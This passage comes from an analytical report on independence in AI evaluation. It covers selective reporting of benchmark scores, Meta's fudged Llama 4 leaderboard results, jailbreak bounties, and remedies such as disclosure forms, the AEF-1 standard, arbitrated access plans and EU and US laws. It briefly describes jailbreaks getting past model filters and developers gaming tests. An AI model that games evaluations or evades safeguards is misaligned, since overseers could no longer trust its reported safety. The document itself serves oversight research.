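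Other comparisons suggest a smaller effect. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* compared similar trials within the same reviews. In preliminary results from about a fifth of its data, the odds ratios in commercially funded trials were about 10% more favourable. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding, but the most cited trials are not a typical sample.

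In early research on animals, the bias can even run the other way, as *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found for statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. Industry estimates may have been more modest because a company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials would lose money by fooling itself at this stage. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. An AI developer might likewise be careful with the tests it uses for its own decisions and more generous in how it describes the results.

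The drug evidence makes bias in AI claims more likely but can't show how large it is. A drug trial follows a fixed treatment for weeks or months, while an AI developer can test dozens of versions in a few days and so has more results to choose from. But outsiders can test a chatbot the afternoon it is released, which is impossible with a new drug. Drug researchers also had many trials of the same product with different funders, whereas outsiders seldom get to repeat a developer's test on the same version of a closed AI model. Where several organisations have scored the same model, Reuel and colleagues found that the scores often differ, but a difference alone doesn't show which organisation scored it too generously.

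### What developers can say in reply

Developers usually know best how to get good performance out of their own models, so handing the whole test to outsiders could bias capability scores downwards. This is a good reason for the developer to help with the test, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to its harness, but not a reason for the developer to also choose which scores to publish.

Reputation gives developers some reason not to exaggerate. The Llama 4 episode embarrassed Meta and probably made other companies more careful about entering a special version of a model on a leaderboard. But outsiders could download Llama 4 and compare it with the leaderboard version. Reputation is a much weaker check on claims about a company's internal monitoring, because outsiders may never have enough access to catch an error. Even if they do catch one, the correction may come after the model's launch.

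Developers do publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic disclosed that experts had broken a system whose bounty had found no breaks, and METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are public. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of the argument, that developers suppress every bad result, but weaker evidence against bias, which requires only that bad results be less likely to be published than good ones. Some disclosures are also hard to avoid. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have hidden its agents' break-in at another company.

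Challengers can bias the record too. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of a certain kind of request. Someone who tries 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one such answer, and can post a screenshot of it without mentioning the other attempts. The screenshot makes the failure look much more common than it is, through the same kind of selection that inflates a best-of-27 score.

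These opposite biases don't reliably cancel out. Challengers exaggerate the failures they can find, mostly in products that anyone can use, while developers have the most control over tests of unreleased models and internal systems. A reader may therefore think a public chatbot is worse than it is and trust the company's private safeguards too much.

### Deliberate deception

None of this requires anyone to lie. A team that tests 27 versions and releases the best one may believe its score is right, because the winner of a fair comparison looks like the best version. Deception requires someone to know that readers will get a false impression and to want or accept that.

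Meta's Llama 4 is the case with the best evidence of intent. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is an admission by a very senior insider, but LeCun had left the company, and the quotation doesn't establish who decided what.

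The paper cites this case alongside OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath and concludes that well-resourced institutions are "not hesitating" to use benchmarks for their own ends. Two cases can't support a claim that broad, especially as the paper concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems.

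Intent can also change as people learn more. Before April 2025, a developer could plausibly have overlooked how much the best of many private scores owes to luck. Singh and colleagues have since explained the problem publicly, and the site's organisers agree the effect exists, though they think it is small and temporary. A developer that now advertises such a score before fresh votes come in, without mentioning the versions that lost, has much less excuse.

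## Rules that would move the terms out of the developer's hands

A developer can advertise the best of 27 private scores because no rule requires it to disclose the other 26. The proposed remedies range from a form that discloses a test's terms to laws that take some of those terms out of the developer's control. The stronger remedies cost more and take longer, and several depend on institutions that don't exist yet.

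### A statement of terms with every result

The mildest remedy would let the developer keep choosing the terms but require it to attach them to every result in a standard form. For Anthropic's first large bounty, the form would be one paragraph listing 183 active hunters, at least 3,000 hours of attempts, a top prize of $15,000, the use of language models as judges, a rule that the jailbreak had to work on all ten questions, and a version of the product that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The developer would also have to state how many other versions and tests have results it is keeping private. With that disclosure, visitors to Chatbot Arena would have learned about Meta's other versions.

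Governments have begun to list what such a form should contain. The list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), includes the methods, the system's configuration, and the result's uncertainty and limits. Evaluators may withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that government testers at a meeting had not settled how flexible a standard report template should be, because evaluations vary so much.

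Those testers belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), or NAAIMES, which has ten members, including the EU. Its July 2026 guide explains how to run and report a test, but it covers only automated tests, not bounties or investigations that rely on interviews.

The developers' own guidance is looser, and neither document is binding. The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", so the developer decides whether an outside test happens.

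The main objection to a form is that filling it in can become a formality. A developer can write "confidential" wherever an answer would be awkward, and an accurate form doesn't strengthen a weak test. But the form would take very little work to complete, because the developer already knows the answers.

### A minimum standard set by evaluators

Evaluators can also agree on terms that a test must meet before they call it independent. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published such a standard, called AEF-1. Transluce, the non-profit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as "a standard and checklist". SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, explains under five headings how it applies the standard.

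| Clause | What SecureBio does | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version close to the one going on sale and for one without safeguards, then reports what it got and whether that was enough | Whether to provide either |
| Conflicts of interest | Accepts no developer control and no fee that depends on the findings, and discloses its funding | Whether to invite it back |
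| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up | How long the model is available |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes the tests, tools, settings, results and dates of access | What to publish about its own tests |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and states whether the cuts affect its conclusions | What to identify as confidential |

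The analytic autonomy clause is the clearest improvement on the contract wording OpenAI published in 2025, which required testers to get their text approved. SecureBio shows developers a draft so they can point out confidential business information, but developers may not use redactions to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so at least one evaluator has, by its own account, worked with OpenAI and kept to this standard.

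AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it, but not developers. Its terms hold only if developers can't find evaluators willing to accept weaker ones, and a developer that dislikes the standard can hire a consultancy that hasn't adopted it.

The clause on sensitive information also lets an evaluator complete the AEF-1 checklist while publishing little of the evidence that persuaded it. METR answered the checklist in its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, even though Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

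Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the checklist's clause on conflicts of interest. The checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one METR employee had left OpenAI shortly before working on a METR report that covered it, and that the report's checklist didn't show this.

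He is right about the checklist but slightly too critical of the standard, which also has a general clause instructing evaluators to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation". METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, even though its answer to the narrower question was no. Adding a question about the past four years would fix most of this with almost no effort.

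A rival's ownership of an evaluator is harder to deal with. AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under test, but it only requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire would probably be biased towards judging OpenAI too harshly, whereas people usually fear that an evaluator invited by the developer will be too lenient.

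### Conditions for working inside the companies

In September 2026, shortly after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and all of them signed in a personal capacity. The letter makes demands of developers as well as evaluators:

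- Evaluators should have full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and views, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and able to speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and critical intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
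- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should get the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out. The partnership fails the first condition because the two companies have a joint business group that helps other firms adopt Claude. Anthropic has done better on the second condition. By mid-October, it was working with METR and SecureBio as well as Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

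OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The agreements could meet those commitments without providing the access Altman promised, because companies that signed the Accord pledged to partner with independent outside evaluators, and a company can do that on almost any terms.

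The exception for intellectual property leaves developers with considerable control over what is published. A company could argue that its computing figures are critical intellectual property, which would again keep readers from seeing much of the evidence about the speed of AI research. The time limit is useful because it should at least keep a company from delaying a report indefinitely.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This would make it much clearer what each test is supposed to show. But if the developer writes the claims, it can leave out the ones it would struggle to defend. Apollo also warns that these evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take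 serious unresolved concerns to the board, and they want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt.

All these conditions are voluntary. Developers object that meeting them takes staff time and could leak information, and a company that ignores the letter risks little more than criticism.

### A recorded plan and a binding arbitrator

Kalkar and colleagues would give the final say over disputed access to somebody outside the test. Before testing, the evaluator would record a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods, and what access it needs and for how long. An oversight body would check that the requested access is proportionate to the risk. The evaluator would have to justify any later change to the plan, and its report would have to separate the tests it planned from those it added later.

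A recorded plan would make it harder to change the success criterion without anyone noticing. Anthropic's papers on its bounties used more than one definition of a universal jailbreak. With a plan on file, readers could see which definition the company had chosen before testing began.

Medical journals adopted a similar rule when they began to require that trials be registered in advance. In psychiatric research, the advantage that drug companies' own trials showed was smaller after that. But a plan covers only the tests that somebody records, so a developer could still try 27 versions in private and then invite an evaluator to record a plan for testing the best one.

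To see how the arbitrator would work, suppose a developer claims that its new model can't give a novice serious help with making a dangerous virus.

1. The evaluator records a plan to ask the model 100 questions over ten days, on the developer's own computers. It wants a version without filters, because an attacker might get past them. The claim fails if that version gives useful answers to more than 20 questions.
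2. The developer refuses, saying that dangerous answers could leak. Under the scheme it has to offer an alternative, so it proposes that its own staff put the questions to the unfiltered model and hand over edited answers.
3. The evaluator replies in writing that a real user would ask follow-up questions, and that the editing could remove the very details it needs to judge.
4. The arbitrator, whom neither side controls, decides whether the alternative is good enough. She rules that it isn't and orders the developer to provide access.
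5. If the developer complies, the test goes ahead as planned. If it still refuses, the evaluator tests the filtered version, which declines 97 of the 100 questions.
6. In that case, the evaluator reports that the filters stopped 97 of 100 direct requests. On whether the model could help a novice without them, it reports "insufficient evidence".

The developer could then dispute the findings, and a panel of other qualified evaluators would review them. The public would get a statement of the result, its limits and exactly what the evaluator examined. Without these rules, the developer could announce that outside experts had tested the model for virus risks and that it had refused 97% of their questions. The announcement would be true, but the evaluator would not have tested the original claim.

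Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding so that a developer can't get a pass by withholding information. But if failing a test blocks a model's release and an insufficient finding doesn't, a developer that expects to fail has a reason to refuse access. The rule therefore works only if regulators treat the two outcomes alike when deciding whether a model can be released. Kalkar and colleagues leave that decision to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers because they think an evaluator should supply evidence rather than verdicts.

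Legal authority alone may not get auditors the evidence they need. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company to answer data requests about its algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide complete and credible records on time, which hindered later audits.

Evaluators could also abuse the process by asking for everything and then blaming the developer for the gaps. The oversight body's check on their requests is meant to prevent this.

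Delay is the biggest practical problem. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a four-week dispute would take up about half the time between releases. The ruling could come too late to matter if the developer may launch while it waits, but if the developer has to wait, an evaluator could hold up a launch by starting a dispute. A short, fixed deadline for the arbitrator would reduce both risks.

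Most of the bodies in this scheme don't exist yet, but a developer and an evaluator could adopt part of it now by naming an arbitrator in their contract and agreeing that the evaluator may publish the plan and any refusal.

### What the law requires so far

The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Companies can be exempt if a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. The code lets developers choose their evaluators and doesn't define "sufficient" access.

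The European Commission's AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators, which would limit developers' choice of evaluator. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop about the system. The scoring rules are not final, but evaluators would need the right expertise and would have to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

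Developers that sign the code must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Such a rule would have required IBM to keep Deep Blue's logs, but IBM would still have held them.

The Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. When it evaluates a model, the Commission chooses the test and the testers.

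Its access is less certain. The AI Act mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the April draft rules, access would include a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the explicit wording and argued that it would reduce the risk of long legal battles.

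Such deep access renews the fear of leaks. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports Carly Tryens's argument that audit rules require security but give little guidance on how to achieve it. She favours an enclave, a closed computing environment meant as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

Illinois has gone furthest among the US states. Its law SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, these developers must commission an annual independent audit and publish a summary. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies.

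The audit requirement is binding, but it controls fewer terms than it seems to. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is that the developer publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had complied even if the testing described in its framework was weak.

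The developer also still picks the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues warn that AI companies could shop around in the same way, and propose that an independent fund assign the evaluators instead. Yearly audits would also be infrequent, with about one for every six models if releases stay two months apart.

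In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate the testers. Under SB 813, an organisation can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law gives evaluators any access, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to use a designated organisation. The laws could still help later, because a rule that makes testing compulsory needs a list of qualified testers.

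Connecticut's pilot scheme is voluntary, but companies that pass verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, meaning the result may help them defend a lawsuit. This incentive could create demand for testing, but also for lenient testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

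The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that is not yet law, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Developers would no longer decide whether to be tested, and they would have less choice of tester. The bill would also give the department power over who may test, which is a concern because its own AI testing centre has grown closer to the White House. A separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would override some state laws on AI.

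Developers are also trying to shape these rules. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. If the bill passed as written, a company being tested would have drafted the success criterion for its own industry, though Congress can change the numbers and a developer may have good reasons to want a high threshold.

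The federal government already tests some models under a "voluntary framework" that a June 2026 executive order called for. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month it was issued, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

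This moves power away from developers, but the public can't see the terms that replaced theirs. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials hold every company to the same standard.

The table compares what each remedy would do to the individual terms.

| Term | Standard statement | AEF-1 and the September conditions | Recorded plan and arbitrator | EU code and Illinois law |
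|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Discloses it | No specific rule | Names the version under test | No specific rule |
| Match conditions | Discloses them | Evaluator chooses the methods | Evaluator sets them in advance | Code requires enough time but doesn't define it |
| Access | Discloses it | Evaluator reports shortfalls; letter asks for employee-level access | Arbitrator settles disputes | Code requires "sufficient" access |
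| Success criterion | Discloses it | Evaluator controls the analysis | Evaluator records it before testing | Illinois audits compliance with the law |
| Records | States who holds them | Letter asks for access to relevant data | Oversight body receives the full record | Code makes developers keep them for ten years |
| Publication | Shows what is missing | Limits the grounds for redaction | Requires a public statement | Illinois requires a summary |
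| Permission | Discloses it | Letter asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits | No protection for uninvited testers | No safe harbour for uninvited testers |
| Payment and selection | Discloses them | No pay that depends on findings | Needs a separate fund to assign evaluators | Developer still chooses the evaluator |
| Main objection | Box-ticking | Developers can refuse | Delay | Cost, leaks and box-ticking |
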